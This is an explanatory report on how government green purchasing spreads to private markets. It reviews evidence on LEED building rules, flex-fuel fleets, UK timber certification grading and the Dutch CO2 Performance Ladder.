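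Simcoe and Toffel looked for signs of this problem. Earlier registrations and accreditations did not predict which cities adopted a rule, and private registrations had followed similar trends in adopting cities and their controls. But before the rules took effect, professionals in neighbouring cities were already gaining accreditation faster than those in the control cities. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate had alerted these professionals to a coming rule. That would fit the deadlock explanation, since architects could prepare for a customer they had good reason to expect. The early accreditations would also fit a region that was moving towards green building anyway, in which case the rules would explain less of the growth in accreditation in neighbouring cities.

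Developers may also have expected cities that required LEED for their own buildings to require it for private ones next, as a few had done. California's statewide green building policy took effect in August 2009, which is one reason the study stops in 2008. Expecting the state policy would have affected developers in adopting and control cities alike, so that effect largely cancels out, but the effect of expecting a local mandate would not. If so, private green building may have risen because the buyer was also a regulator, and a large customer without that power could not expect the same response.

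One bias runs the other way, because the pool of possible controls for adopting cities included their neighbours, where private green building also rose.

*Determinants of Green Building Adoption* (Fuerst, Kontokosta and McAllister, 2014) gives more reason for caution. It compared the share of commercial space with LEED certification across 174 American urban areas and found that, of the policies examined, only a mandatory requirement to certify new buildings had a significant positive effect. Voluntary imitation did not show up at this larger scale. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The effect of one city's rule could easily disappear in figures for a whole urban area, and a few years of new projects barely change the total stock of buildings, of which LEED accounted for less than 1 percent.

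### Registered buildings and saved energy

Simcoe and Toffel counted registrations because certification usually came two or three years later, too late for many projects in their data. They heard that few registered buildings failed to certify, but BuildingGreen cites a figure of about 30 percent, and its writer suspected that many of these were never built. Some of the extra private projects may therefore never have gone beyond the planning stage.

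Certification doesn't guarantee lower energy use either, because a developer can earn many of the points for things other than energy efficiency. In one survey cited by Simcoe and Toffel, 121 certified projects used 25 to 30 percent less energy than the national average for comparable buildings, but the owners volunteered the data.

Clay, Severnini and Sun (2021), in *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?*, made a stricter comparison by following 60 federal buildings that earned LEED certification after a retrofit and similar ones that did not. Certification reduced energy use by an estimated 3 percent, with a margin of error ranging from a 12 percent fall to a 6 percent rise. Federal buildings without LEED were also becoming more efficient, which left less room for certification to reduce energy use further.

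Energy use varied with the kind of points a building earned. Buildings with energy scores one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher used 12.6 percent less energy, while those with water scores one standard deviation higher used 6.3 percent more. Clay and colleagues think this is because budgets were limited, and money spent on saving water was not available for saving energy. Federal retrofits are an imperfect guide to new private offices in California, but a city that wanted energy savings would have done better to require energy points than a LEED level.

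### Where the researchers expect less spillover

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result to markets where the government buys little, where the practice brings buyers few direct benefits, or where the standard is already mature. Construction had none of these drawbacks. Federal, state and local governments accounted for 26 percent of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, a larger share than in any industry except munitions. Developers could hope for higher rents and lower energy bills. LEED was just becoming the leading standard, so suppliers had a reason to wait until they knew which standard customers would choose.

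Getting a market to settle on one standard can also be risky, because if a government picks a weak standard, architects and suppliers will train and stock up for that one. Simcoe and Toffel could not tell whether the city rules had locked California into LEED or whether LEED would have won anyway over its main alternative, EPA's Energy Star label for buildings.

### Flex-fuel cars and ethanol stations

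The spread of ethanol fuel in the American Midwest offers a second test of the deadlock explanation. A flex-fuel car can run on petrol or on E85, a blend of 85 percent ethanol and 15 percent petrol. Drivers may wait to buy a flex-fuel car until local stations sell E85, while station owners may wait to sell E85 until more drivers have these cars. Federal and state rules required many government fleets to buy alternative-fuel vehicles, which were often flex-fuel cars.

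Corts (2010), in *Building Out Alternative Fuel Retail Infrastructure*, studied six states with more than 60 percent of the country's E85 stations. According to Corts's own summary in Resources, *Flex-Fuel Vehicles and Alternative Fuel Infrastructure*, the data covered 567 counties, and a county had on average one more E85 station for every 100 to 170 flex-fuel vehicles in government fleets. Fleet managers might have put these vehicles where ethanol was already on sale, which would reverse cause and effect. The result held when Corts controlled for the total size of each county's government fleet and also used instrumental variables.

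Corts could show that filling stations responded, but not whether private drivers then bought more flex-fuel cars. Shriver (2010) tested this in *Network Effects in Alternative Fuel Adoption*, using sales from 2001 to 2006 in about 7,000 zip codes across six states. An additional E85 station raised consumers' purchases of flex-fuel vehicles by 12 percent. In a simulation of 400 Midwestern markets, this response to fuel availability accounted for 27.5 percent of the flex-fuel vehicles on the road by 2006 and 9.4 percent of the E85 stations.

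The two studies disagree about how much fleets help. Corts estimated that a government vehicle did about as much to support a station as two private ones. Shriver found that it took seven fleet vehicles to match one private vehicle. Most of Shriver's fleets belonged to companies, so the result doesn't directly test government purchasing, but it makes Corts's figure less certain.

The market also suited the policy unusually well. Agencies could run their flex-fuel cars on ordinary petrol until an alternative-fuel pump opened nearby, so buying early did not leave them with useless vehicles. The cars usually cost no more than petrol-only versions. Government fleets did not have to persuade manufacturers to start making them, because adding the feature cost only $50 to $100 and earned manufacturers generous credits under federal fuel-economy rules.

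The number of E85 stations grew from around 400 in 2005 to more than 2,300 at the end of 2010. Even so, only about 2 percent of American fuel retailers sold E85 a few years later, according to Automotive Fleet. EPA was planning to reduce its ethanol requirements for 2014, citing weak demand for higher-ethanol blends.

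## Government timber buying and private forest certification

The Californian cities adopted LEED unchanged. The British government also relied on private standards to buy sustainable timber, but it graded them first. Two of the schemes that received low grades changed their rules within nine months.

The government needed outside help because a buyer can't tell from a plank how the forest was managed. A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use, but wood from a well-run forest may look exactly like illegally felled wood. It was also unlikely that any of the government's hundreds of purchasing officers were experts in forest policy, according to *Buying Right*, Brack's (2018) report for the environmental group WWF.

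The UK issued voluntary guidance on buying legal or sustainable timber in 1997 and made it binding on central government in 2000. According to the trade journal TTJ, the policy grew stricter because Greenpeace had embarrassed the government over illegal wood in public contracts. By 2004 suppliers had to prove that their timber was legal, and departments gave priority to bids offering timber from sustainably managed forests.

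### Tracing wood back to the forest

A forest certificate shows that an independent auditor has checked a forest's management against a private scheme's standard. A chain-of-custody certificate shows that a business handling the wood afterwards, such as a sawmill, importer or merchant, can trace certified wood through its own operations. If one business in the chain has no certificate, the formal proof stops there, even though the wood is the same.

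According to TTJ, the government accepted two types of evidence. Category A is certification under a scheme that the government has approved. Category B is any other evidence, such as audit statements, official documents or a supplier's own declaration, and has to be judged case by case. For years the Central Point of Expertise on Timber (CPET), a free advisory service paid for by the environment department, Defra, did this judging. The government couldn't require a particular scheme, because EU purchasing rules only let it set criteria.

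Buyers rarely needed timber from uncertified forests. In 2010 CPET estimated that they could find products with Category A evidence in 60 to 70 percent of cases (Brack 2014, *Promoting Legal and Sustainable Timber*). Most of the rest came from certified forests but had a broken chain of custody. Only 2 to 5 percent of cases involved uncertified forests, generally for tropical timbers, often with specialist uses such as harbour defences.

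### The 2004 grading

Two consultancies, ProForest and ERM, assessed five schemes for the government. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) works internationally, as does the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which endorses national schemes. The others were the Canadian Standards Association (CSA), the North American Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) and the Malaysian Timber Certification Council (MTCC).

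The consultants scored each scheme 0, 1 or 2 on each of 26 criteria. To count as proof of legality, a scheme needed at least 1 point on every legality criterion. To count as proof of sustainability, it needed at least 1 point on every relevant criterion and 75 percent of the possible total. If all 26 criteria applied, the pass mark would be 39 points out of 52, but a scheme with 50 points and a single zero would still fail.

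All five schemes passed on legality, but only FSC and CSA passed on sustainability, as Defra announced on November 9, 2004.

| Scheme | Grade in 2004 | Main shortcoming | Later rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC | Legal and sustainable | None that affected the grade | Kept its grade |
| CSA | Legal and sustainable | None that affected the grade | Kept its grade |
| SFI | Legal only | Certificates didn't show how much of a product was certified wood | Sustainable from August 2005 |
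| PEFC | Legal only | Too little outside involvement in setting standards; too little consultation and public information | Sustainable on probation from August 2005, confirmed December 2006 |
| MTCC | Legal only | Too little outside involvement in setting standards | Still legal only in the 2008 review |

SFI's forests met the sustainability criteria, but a product needed at least 70 percent certified or recycled material to qualify, and the SFI label didn't show the percentage.

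PEFC's problem was that its documents gave forest owners' associations the job of starting work on certification criteria and did not clearly require a balance of interests. TTJ thought PEFC had probably deserved to fail but that FSC should have failed too. FSC had issued certificates in 61 countries but had approved national standards in only nine. Elsewhere, its certifiers adapted a generic standard after a quick local consultation. The points system left room for judgement, and the graders had arguably been more lenient with FSC.

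### Why the schemes changed their rules

Defra gave the schemes and the timber industry six months before departments would start treating the schemes differently. By August 2005, SFI had introduced a way to track the percentage of certified wood, and PEFC required more openness and wider involvement, according to Bond, a reporter for the news site edie. The government accepted both as proof of sustainability but put PEFC on probation until its national schemes adopted the changes.

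TTJ reported that the 2006 review found that some had not, yet departments continued to accept PEFC timber as sustainable. PEFC then agreed to require a review by a panel of experts, previously optional, for every national scheme that sought its endorsement. The government confirmed its approval on December 18, 2006.

The policy very probably caused these changes directly, since they came soon after the grading and addressed the faults it had identified. A TTJ column giving PEFC's side said PEFC had made several changes "to meet CPET criteria". PEFC also had customers to protect, since more than 300 British companies held its chain-of-custody certificates. According to Brack, even FSC, which had passed, later revised some practices that had received only partial marks.

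Campaigners still deserve some of the credit. They had helped bring about the stricter policy, and WWF sat on the board that reviewed the grading criteria. Without them the government might never have graded any certification schemes. But general pressure from campaigners doesn't explain why PEFC made these particular changes when it did.

It is unclear whether the new rules changed any forests. The 2004 assessors read documents and spoke to the schemes' staff, but did not check results in the forest. WWF, Greenpeace and two other groups objected in *UK government decision undermines its own timber policy* (2006) that the 2006 review had not checked them either, and Greenpeace accused ministers of "green-washing bad logging practices". Unlike Energy Star before 2011, the schemes used independent auditors, but the government accepted the auditors' work without checking it.

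Grading still gave the government influence it would not have had by just naming acceptable labels. Germany's policy asks for FSC, PEFC or equivalent timber and so accepts whatever those schemes require. Denmark wrote its own criteria in 2007, switched to the German approach in 2010, then adopted criteria closely based on Britain's in 2014. Britain could also add criteria, and its 2010 assessment had six new ones, including social criteria, according to TTJ (2011). An official review in 2015, *Forest certification schemes*, found that both FSC and PEFC still met the standard.

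### The rise in certified timber

The best figures on market share come from Moore (2009), in *UK Timber Industry Certification*, a survey for the industry's trade association.

| Timber and panels | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All UK production and imports | 66.7% | 83.6% |
| All imports | 55.8% | 81.4% |
| Imported softwood | 57.8% | 91.3% |
| Imported hardwood plywood | 23.8% | 34.2% |
| Imported hardwood | 10.7% | 15.9% |

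*Share certified under any scheme*

Only 36 of the 76 companies Moore contacted replied, and the importers among them handled about a fifth of imports. The 55 percent figure for certified timber covers imports alone, but later accounts, including both of Brack's 2014 papers, say that certified timber grew from 55 to over 80 percent of the whole market.

The recession also exaggerates the change. The total volume of timber fell from 17.6 to 14.4 million cubic metres, while certified timber rose by only 2 percent, from 11.8 to 12.0 million. Uncertified timber fell by 60 percent. Even slight growth was a good result in a shrinking market, but certified timber's share rose mostly because uncertified sales collapsed.

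Government buying probably caused little of this rise. Until April 2009 departments only had to prefer sustainable timber, and the whole rise took place under that weaker rule. *UK Government's Timber Procurement Policy*, a Defra official's slides from June 2007 (Andrew, 2007), described public demand for certified timber as "still low" and suggested that the flexible policy was to blame. Importers may have been preparing for the stricter rule, but more than half of imports were already certified in 2005.

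Moore partly credits a shift towards Scandinavian suppliers, since the vast majority of Swedish and Finnish forests were already certified. This fits the product figures, which show that certification spread fastest in softwood. It remained rare in hardwood, even though concern about illegal logging, especially in the tropics, had prompted the policy. In *Out on a limb*, CPET's manager, Nielsen, put the certified share of tropical timber imports at less than 20 percent in about 2010.

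Trends abroad don't settle the question. In the Netherlands, which also had a detailed government policy, the certified share rose from 13 percent in 2005 to 68 percent in 2011. In Belgium it rose from 15 percent in 2008 to over 40 percent in 2012, after several industry federations agreed on a target. Government purchases probably made up less than 2 percent of the Belgian timber market (Martin and Ghazali 2015, *The Impact of Timber Procurement Policies*), so other buyers or the industry itself must have caused most of the increase there.

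British retailers and other large companies were also making their own commitments. Efeca, a consultancy that studied the UK policy in 2010, called the policy one driver of change, alongside pressure from campaigners and companies' efforts to manage risk. An EU law banning illegal timber from the market makes the policy's effect harder to isolate in later years, but the EU agreed the law in 2010 and applied it from March 2013, too late to explain much of the rise by 2008.

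### How much timber the government bought

Nielsen estimated that the government estate used 15 percent of the timber products on the UK market. BWF's *Government adds social criteria to its timber procurement policy* (2010) gives a figure of 40 percent, but this includes local councils and other public bodies, which were encouraged but not required to follow the policy. Brack cites a rough estimate that bodies outside central government may account for as much as 80 percent of public purchasing. If that held for timber, central government would buy only about 8 percent of the UK market.

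British suppliers told Martin and Ghazali that the policy affected 20 to 40 percent of sales, directly or indirectly. This suggests considerable spillover, but the figures are suppliers' impressions, not measured sales. The effect may have been smaller at first. Moore's survey found that in 2005 public and private customers together specifically asked for certified products in only about 10 percent of importers' sales. If the government was using 15 percent of the country's timber, many of its own orders can't have asked for certification.

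### Why suppliers might certify everything

By 2008 customers were asking for certification in 34 percent of import sales, but 81 percent of imports were certified. So nearly half of imported timber was certified without the customer asking for it.

A merchant who sells both certified and uncertified softwood has to store and record them separately, and risks running out of one while holding plenty of the other. If certified wood costs little more, it is simpler to stock only that. According to Brack, the policy reached private customers mainly through this preference for simple supply chains. The same reasoning made a separate federal computer model unattractive in 1993. Certified tropical hardwood was scarce, so a merchant who stocked only certified hardwood would have had much less to sell.

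Large suppliers adopted certification faster than small ones. Moore links this to their industrial and public customers, who increasingly wanted proof of where timber came from. This is some evidence that the policy worked, though large companies could also pay for audits more easily and were more exposed to pressure from campaigners.

The authority building venues for the 2012 London Olympics appointed a panel of 16 companies to supply only legal and sustainable timber. Those that replied to Moore said they had changed nothing to qualify, so the condition had selected companies that already complied.

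The government also influenced the supply of certified timber as a forest owner. In 2008 all the softwood from Britain's public forests was certified, compared with 68 percent of that from private forests. Sawmills that bought from the state therefore received certified logs whether or not their customers wanted them.

### Weak checks and the closure of CPET

As of April 2018, central departments and their agencies had to buy timber that was legal and sustainable, or recycled. They could also buy timber with an EU-recognised export licence. A few producing countries had agreed to introduce these licences, but only Indonesia was issuing them. If nothing suitable was available, departments and agencies could accept timber that was only legal. The rules covered paper and furniture as well as building timber. Wales and Northern Ireland had adopted the same policy, but Scotland preferred an older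 version that required only that timber be legal.

Departments often failed to follow these rules. In WWF's 2013 survey, only 6 of 21 departments fully complied, and they checked fewer than 10 percent of the relevant contracts. When WWF followed up in 2017, the tax authority said it rarely asked suppliers for their evidence. Defra, which had created the policy, had the right to check its suppliers but knew of no case where it had done so.

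Brack also analysed the government's annual reports. Departments supplied 88 percent of the required information in 2012–13 but only 60 percent in 2015–16. Where they did report, they scored an average of 79 percent for compliance. This is a points score, not the share of timber that met the rules. The defence and justice ministries, which together accounted for over 80 percent of spending on timber products, scored slightly below average.

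The government had created CPET to judge Category B evidence. When it closed CPET in 2016, purchasing officers had to judge that evidence themselves. That December, the government also stopped requiring departments to report figures on the timber they bought, and asked only for a description of their systems and actions.

Brack found that the government had also not made clear whether it would keep reassessing the FSC and PEFC certification schemes after the closure. PEFC had changed its rules to avoid losing government approval. Without regular reviews, a scheme could relax its rules and stay on the government's approved list.

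## The Dutch CO2 Performance Ladder

The Dutch CO2 Performance Ladder certifies how a company is run, whereas Energy Star, LEED and the timber schemes certify a product, a building or a forest. To earn a certificate, a company must measure its carbon dioxide emissions, plan how to cut them and publish its progress. Certified companies get an advantage when they bid for public contracts.

Dutch public bodies first used the Ladder in 2009, when the rail network manager ProRail applied it to 6 of 15 projects. Seventy-five public bodies were using it by 2016, in 9.3 percent of the tenders on the national procurement website, according to *Evaluation of the CO2 Performance Ladder* (Schep, Bachaus and colleagues, 2023), a report by the consultancy CE Delft. Most of the certified companies work in construction and civil engineering. A nonprofit foundation, SKAO, has owned the scheme since 2011.

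### Levels and yearly audits

Until 2025 the Ladder had five levels. *Improving energy and carbon management in construction and civil engineering companies* (Rietbergen, Opstelten and Blok, 2016) describes them. The table lists the main requirements on emissions. Companies also have to communicate their policy and take part in industry initiatives.

| Old level | What the company must do | Equivalent step since 2025 |
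|---|---|---|
| 1 | Know part of its energy use and look for savings | 1 |
| 2 | Know its energy use and have a reduction target in words | 1 |
| 3 | Calculate its own emissions and set a numerical target | 1 |
| 4 | Set targets for its supply chain as well | 2 or 3 |
| 5 | Meet its targets and get emissions figures from its main suppliers | 2 or 3 |

Version 4.0 replaced the levels with three steps: cutting the company's own emissions, cutting its supply chain's emissions, and reaching zero emissions by 2050. Public buyers can use the old levels in tenders until January 14, 2027. All evaluations so far cover the old system.

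An independent certifier checks the company's documents before issuing a certificate, then audits the company every year. A national accreditation agency supervises the certifiers. The public buyer only has to see the certificate.

The audits test procedures more than results, because companies choose their own targets. Among the large companies that Rietbergen and colleagues studied, the targets ranged from 0.1 to 13.5 percent a year.

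### How the discount works

The buyer subtracts a notional discount from each bid before comparing them, but pays the winner the full price. The CO2 Performance Ladder's *Procurement Guide 4.0* (2025) gives this example for a contract worth about €1 million:

| Bidder | Price | Level promised | Notional discount | Price for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1,020,000 | 3 | €153,000 (15%) | €867,000 |
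| B | €1,050,000 | 2 | €105,000 (10%) | €945,000 |
| C | €960,000 | 1 | €48,000 (5%) | €912,000 |

A wins, and the buyer pays €60,000 more than C would have charged. A could have bid up to about €1,073,000, nearly 12 percent more than C, and still won.

Actual discounts can be smaller. Amsterdam gave discounts of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 percent for the five old levels, according to the CO2 Performance Ladder website. If A had been on the top level and C on the lowest, A would still have won with these discounts, but by €12,000 instead of €45,000. Even a few percent matters to construction companies, one of which told Rietbergen and colleagues that a profit margin of 2 or 3 percent was a good result.

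Bidders can promise a level without already holding a certificate. The winner normally has a year to prove that it has reached that level, then must prove it again every year until the project ends. A company that doesn't want to certify its whole organisation can ask a certifier to assess only the project. A winner that falls short pays a penalty, which the guide suggests setting at 1.5 times the part of the discount it didn't earn. If A reached only level 2, it would owe 1.5 × (€153,000 − €102,000), or €76,500.

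According to the guide, European law doesn't let buyers require bidders to hold a certificate, because this would discriminate against companies without one. But one company told Rietbergen and colleagues that it couldn't bid for ProRail's work without a certificate, and a large builder told Schep and colleagues that most public buyers treated the Ladder as an entry requirement.

### Effects on emissions

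Rietbergen and colleagues interviewed 25 certified companies in 2014 and collected emissions figures from 50. The companies' total emissions fell by 7.9 percent a year from 2010 to 2013. A fall in output during the economic downturn accounted for 4.7 percentage points of this, and greater efficiency and cleaner energy accounted for the other 3.2.

To estimate the Ladder's share, the researchers asked the companies about nearly 400 measures they had taken, such as buying green electricity or teaching staff to drive more economically. The companies said they would not have taken 30 percent of the measures without the Ladder. They also rated how far it had encouraged each measure, giving an average of 50 percent. Applying each figure to the 3.2 percent gives a reduction of 1.0 to 1.6 percent a year due to the Ladder.

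This calculation counts measures, not tonnes of carbon dioxide, so checking tyre pressure counts as much as replacing a machine. Companies credited the Ladder most for their purchases of green electricity, but purchased energy accounted for only about 15 percent of the fall in emissions. The study also lacked a good control group because all the major civil engineering companies had already joined. The researchers interviewed seven uncertified companies, but these mainly constructed buildings.

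The 3.2 percent is still well above the 0.5 to 1 percent a year that analysts usually expect from efficiency gains without any policy. The Ladder probably explains some of the difference, though companies were also cutting costs in the downturn, and tax breaks encouraged them to buy efficient cars.

The interviews show more clearly what changed inside the companies. Before joining, most had no organised way of managing energy. One discovered it had been paying the energy bills for offices it no longer owned. Changes on building sites were rarer. One company fitted its machines with switches to stop engines idling, but someone cut the wires in winter because the engines were getting cold.

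Schep and colleagues surveyed 488 certified companies in 2022, 39 percent of the total. The 166 that gave figures had cut their own emissions by an average of 7.7 percent a year (median 5 percent). The researchers concluded that the Ladder was responsible for at most about 3 percentage points of this.

That is a generous upper limit, because it takes the share for the type of measure that the Ladder influenced most and applies it to the whole reduction. That share, up to 46 percent, includes companies that would have taken the measure anyway, but later or on a smaller scale. Counting only companies that would never have taken it reduces the share to 15 percent, and the Ladder's effect to about 1.2 percent a year. The Ladder had little influence on solar panels, which companies were buying because they had become cheap enough to pay for themselves.

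Both evaluations rely on companies' own accounts of what they would have done without the Ladder. Schep and colleagues tried to add a control group of 97 companies that had applied for a certificate, but only 21 replied, and a third of those had already received one. The IKEA Foundation, which paid for the evaluation, had also given SKAO a grant to spread the Ladder across Europe.

### Targets that companies knew they could meet

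Most companies in the 2022 survey had no emissions targets before they joined, so the Ladder got many of them to set targets. It was less successful at making those targets ambitious. Large companies told Schep and colleagues that their boards set targets for other reasons, and that the companies gave the Ladder's auditors the easiest ones. A small builder expected to do better but committed to a cut of a few percent over three years because it was afraid of losing its certificate.

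The discount encouraged this caution. A company on level 5 got the same advantage for promising 0.5 percent a year as for promising 5 percent, but the harder target put its certificate at risk. The dredging company Boskalis promised to cut emissions by 0.5 percent a year relative to its turnover, and by 2013 had cut them by 13.3 percent a year. An earlier paper, *The target-setting process in the CO2 Performance Ladder* (Rietbergen, Van Rheede and Blok, 2015), also found that the scheme didn't necessarily lead companies to set the most ambitious goals.

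Of 46 companies with suitable data in the 2016 study, a third were behind schedule on their targets. Companies at level 5, which had to meet their targets, were no more likely to be on track than the others.

Level 5, the top level, also stopped distinguishing between companies, much as EPEAT Gold did for computers. In some parts of the market nearly every company reached it, so the certificate no longer helped any of them win contracts. One large builder saw big differences in ambition among competitors with level 5 certificates.

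Level 5 companies were supposed to influence their suppliers too. More than half of those surveyed on this point said the Ladder had led to conversations with suppliers about emissions. In interviews, however, companies said their certificates had not changed how suppliers behaved. They had more success when a public buyer set requirements for the materials in a particular project.

### The 2026 innovation study

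Cheap measures such as green electricity contracts can cut emissions only by a limited amount, so it matters whether the Ladder also leads companies to develop better technology. Ryu, Schotanus and Titl (2026), of Utrecht University, tested this in *The Innovation Impact of CO2PL-Based Public Procurement* by combining records of Dutch public contracts, Ladder certificates and patents.

Of the 20,223 companies in the contract records, 9.5 percent had held a Ladder certificate at some point. Only 599 of the 20,223 also appeared in the patent data, because many of the construction and service companies that win public contracts don't patent anything. The study would therefore miss unpatented improvements, such as a cleaner way of laying asphalt. The main analysis used 1,017 companies, including some that had a certificate but had never won a public contract. It lists 781 contract winners, and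 the study doesn't explain why this is more than the 599 found in both datasets.

Ryu and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare companies that had won their first Ladder contract with companies that had not yet won one or never did. They argue that companies can't control when they first win, so the timing is close to random. A company might still win because its technology is improving, but the researchers found no sign that winners' patents had been improving faster than other companies' before the win.

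The study measured innovation with a score from 0 to 100 for the technical quality of a company's patents. Winning a first Ladder contract raised the score by an average of 0.28 points for companies that were certified at the time or became certified within the next two years. Most companies score between 68 and 72, and their scores typically change by less than 0.1 points a year. An increase of 0.28 is therefore relatively large, but it is hard to say what it means in practice because the study gives no example of what a company with a score 0.28 points higher does better.

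| First contract won | Change in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder contract, certified company | 0.28 | below 0.05 |
| Ladder contract, uncertified company | 0.16 | not significant |
| Small Ladder contract, certified company | 0.01 | not significant |
| Large Ladder contract, certified company | 0.51 | 0.059 |
| Ladder contract, certified company in a research-intensive sector | 0.72 | 0.022 |
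| Other green contract, certified company | 0.23 | 0.054 |

*Average estimates from the period five years before to five years after the first win*

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the contracts had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and several of the p-values here are close to 0.05. The estimates and their p-values also depend on how the researchers average the years. With a simpler average, the main effect rises to 0.43 but is no longer significant (p = 0.096), while the effect of large contracts rises to 1.03 and becomes significant (p = 0.021). For medium-sized contracts, the companies' scores were already following different trends before the win, so the estimate can't show an effect.

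Ryu and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that the improvement comes from the management routines that certification requires. The gap between certified companies (0.28) and uncertified ones (0.16) is small compared with the margins of error, and with the simpler average the two effects are almost identical, at 0.426 and 0.424. The estimate for certified companies that won other green contracts is also close to the main one, although most results for such contracts are near zero or too imprecise to interpret.

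The choice of score is another reason for caution. The researchers found no effect on the number of patents, their overall quality or their commercial appeal. They focused on technical quality partly for theoretical reasons and partly because it was the only measure with a robust, significant link to Ladder contracts. Testing several measures on many groups of companies will produce a few significant results by chance.

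SKAO supplied the certificate data and published the study on the Ladder's website. The study names no funder, but it reports its null results and describes its findings as preliminary.

### Certification without a government customer

Private customers automatically get some of the benefit, because a certificate covers the whole company. For example, a road builder that switches to electric cars also uses them to visit its private clients. But most of the measures that Rietbergen and colleagues recorded concerned cars, offices and electricity, so they did little to change how companies built things for public or private clients.

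It is less clear how many companies certify without hoping for public work. In the 2022 survey, 67 percent bid in tenders that used the Ladder, so up to a third had joined without bidding in one. In the Utrecht study's patent sample, 236 of the 417 certified companies had never won a public contract, though some may have bid and lost. Almost a third of the 236 were classed as financial services, a category that may include the parent companies of construction groups.

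Many companies said they joined because their customers required a certificate, but they did not specify whether those customers were public or private. The Dutch bank Rabobank, a private business, also rewarded the certificate by offering financial benefits to companies on level 5.

Certification can also satisfy energy laws. *CO2 Performance ladder certification*, a sales page from the certifier Bureau Veritas, tells large energy users that the new version will meet a European requirement, expected from late 2026, for an energy management system. The Ladder's handbook, CO2-Prestatieladder (2025), says that more than 7,500 organisations were using it in early 2025, compared with the 1,250 participants that SKAO contacted for the 2022 survey. The two figures may not count the same thing, and these legal duties could explain some of any growth.

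Companies showed less interest in the Ladder where it gave them no advantage in winning public contracts. Several let their certificates expire for this reason. The seven uncertified companies interviewed in 2014 gave similar reasons for staying out, and three said they could easily qualify. Almost none of the certified companies had adopted ISO 50001, an international energy management standard that overlaps heavily with level 3 of the Ladder. They may have seen no need for both, but most had done little to manage energy before the Ladder offered them a commercial reward.

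### Belgium and Ireland

The Ladder has spread abroad mainly through other public buyers. Belgium ran several pilots, including a contract for the port of Antwerp in 2022, according to the CO2 Performance Ladder's *Project cases*. An international construction company told Schep and colleagues that it had extended its certificate to its Belgian operations because fewer competitors there had one, so the certificate could still help it win contracts.

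Ireland's national roads agency, TII, first tried the Ladder on a €4 million contract to resurface 11.5 kilometres of motorway in Kildare. Only five companies could bid, and none had a certificate, according to the CO2 Performance Ladder's *First Ladder tender in Ireland*. TII let them promise to reach a level and gave the winner until three months after the work ended to do so. The Construction Industry Federation's *CO2 Performance Ladder Guidance* (2026) now tells Irish contractors that joining is voluntary but could earn them a notional discount of up to 10 percent.

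*Accelerating Decarbonization Through the Power of Procurement*, by the think tank IISD, found demand for the Ladder among public authorities elsewhere in Europe. Those authorities wanted a tested method with independent checks. Neither the Belgian pilots nor the Irish contract has produced evidence that private customers there have started asking for certificates.

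## What winning green contracts does to firms in Europe and the United States

The Dutch CO2 Performance Ladder mostly reached construction companies, but studies of other green purchasing cover many industries. They link public contract records to company surveys, emissions reports and accounts, then compare firms that won green contracts with firms that didn't. Most find some improvement among the winners, but very few look at what happened to anyone else.

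### How often European buyers ask

Public buyers in the EU can reward greener bids but mostly don't have to, and two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice settled how far they can go. In 2002 the Court upheld Helsinki's choice of a bus operator, which the city had made partly because the operator's buses were quieter and less polluting. A losing bidder had argued that only economic merits could count. In a 2003 Austrian case, the Court accepted that a buyer of electricity could favour renewable sources. *Does green public procurement trigger environmental innovations?* (Krieger and Zipperer, 2022) treats the second ruling as the legal basis for criteria about how a supplier makes a product rather than what the product does.

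In 2008, the European Commission proposed that half of all public tenders be green by 2010. Actual use looks much lower. *The Effects of Public Procurement Requirements and Voluntary Standards* (Krieger and Rainville, 2025) cites two counts, published in 2020 and 2021. In one, 7.2 percent of public contracts across the European Economic Area had green award criteria. In the other, 9.4 percent of award notices had environmental criteria, and these accounted for 21.8 percent of the value of purchases.

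These counts don't directly test the target, which referred to tenders that met a common set of EU criteria. They use a looser definition of green, but the first covers only award criteria, so it misses contracts whose specifications require a greener product. Many firms may encounter green requirements through specifications. In the German innovation survey for 2021, 12 percent of firms said requirements in public contracts had been at least moderately important to their environmental innovations. In Krieger and Zipperer's earlier data, which covered award criteria in mostly large contracts, only 1.5 percent of firms won a green contract over ten years.

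### Greener products from German winners

Krieger and Zipperer combined the 2009 and 2015 rounds of that survey with an EU database of public contracts. Both rounds asked firms whether, in the previous three years, they had introduced products or processes that were better for the environment. The combined data covered 6,373 firms. The researchers read the award criteria for 4,764 contracts these firms had won and classed 242 of them as green. Those green contracts went to 94 firms.

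The study then used a form of difference-in-differences to compare firms that had won a green contract in the past three years with firms that had not. The comparison controls for lasting differences between firms that won a green contract at any time from 2006 to 2015 and firms that did not. Only 849 firms answered both survey rounds, so it mostly compares different firms rather than the same firms over time.

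A recent green contract raised the probability of introducing a greener product by 20 percentage points, which is large compared with the sample average of 35 percent. The estimated effect on introducing greener processes was 10 points and not statistically significant. Only about 35 observations had a recent green win, so even the product estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 38 points.

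The researchers checked whether green tenders had simply attracted firms that were already innovative. Firms that won green contracts after 2008 had been no more likely than others to introduce greener products before then. Ordinary public contracts had no positive effect, so the result doesn't just reflect the benefits of having the government as a customer.

The survey counts a product as an innovation if it is new to the firm, even when competitors already sell it. Krieger and Zipperer expect most of the effect to come from products that competitors already sell. If they are right, green tenders mainly led winners to adopt existing greener products, which is useful to a government that wants a known practice to spread.

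### Tenders that cite a standard

Most of the 242 German contracts described their criteria in general terms, such as "environmental aspects" or "sustainability". Only 29 (11.9 percent, according to Krieger and Rainville) referred to criteria such as an eco-label, an emission class or an environmental management standard. Bidders for the other contracts often had to guess what the buyer would reward.

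Naming a standard solves that problem, but if a tender treats the standard as a fixed threshold, suppliers have no reason to exceed it. American refrigerator manufacturers, for example, built to the Energy Star pass mark. Krieger and Rainville distinguish tenders that set a fixed threshold from tenders that treat the standard as a benchmark and reward bids that exceed it.

A survey asked 5,127 German firms about the reasons for their environmental innovations from 2018 to 2020. Firms that named public contract requirements but not voluntary standards were 13 percentage points more likely than firms naming neither to have introduced a product with a significant environmental benefit. The figure was 16 points for firms that named only standards and 18 points for firms that named both, well below the 29 points the two separate figures add up to. Public requirements therefore added just 2 points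 where standards already mattered.

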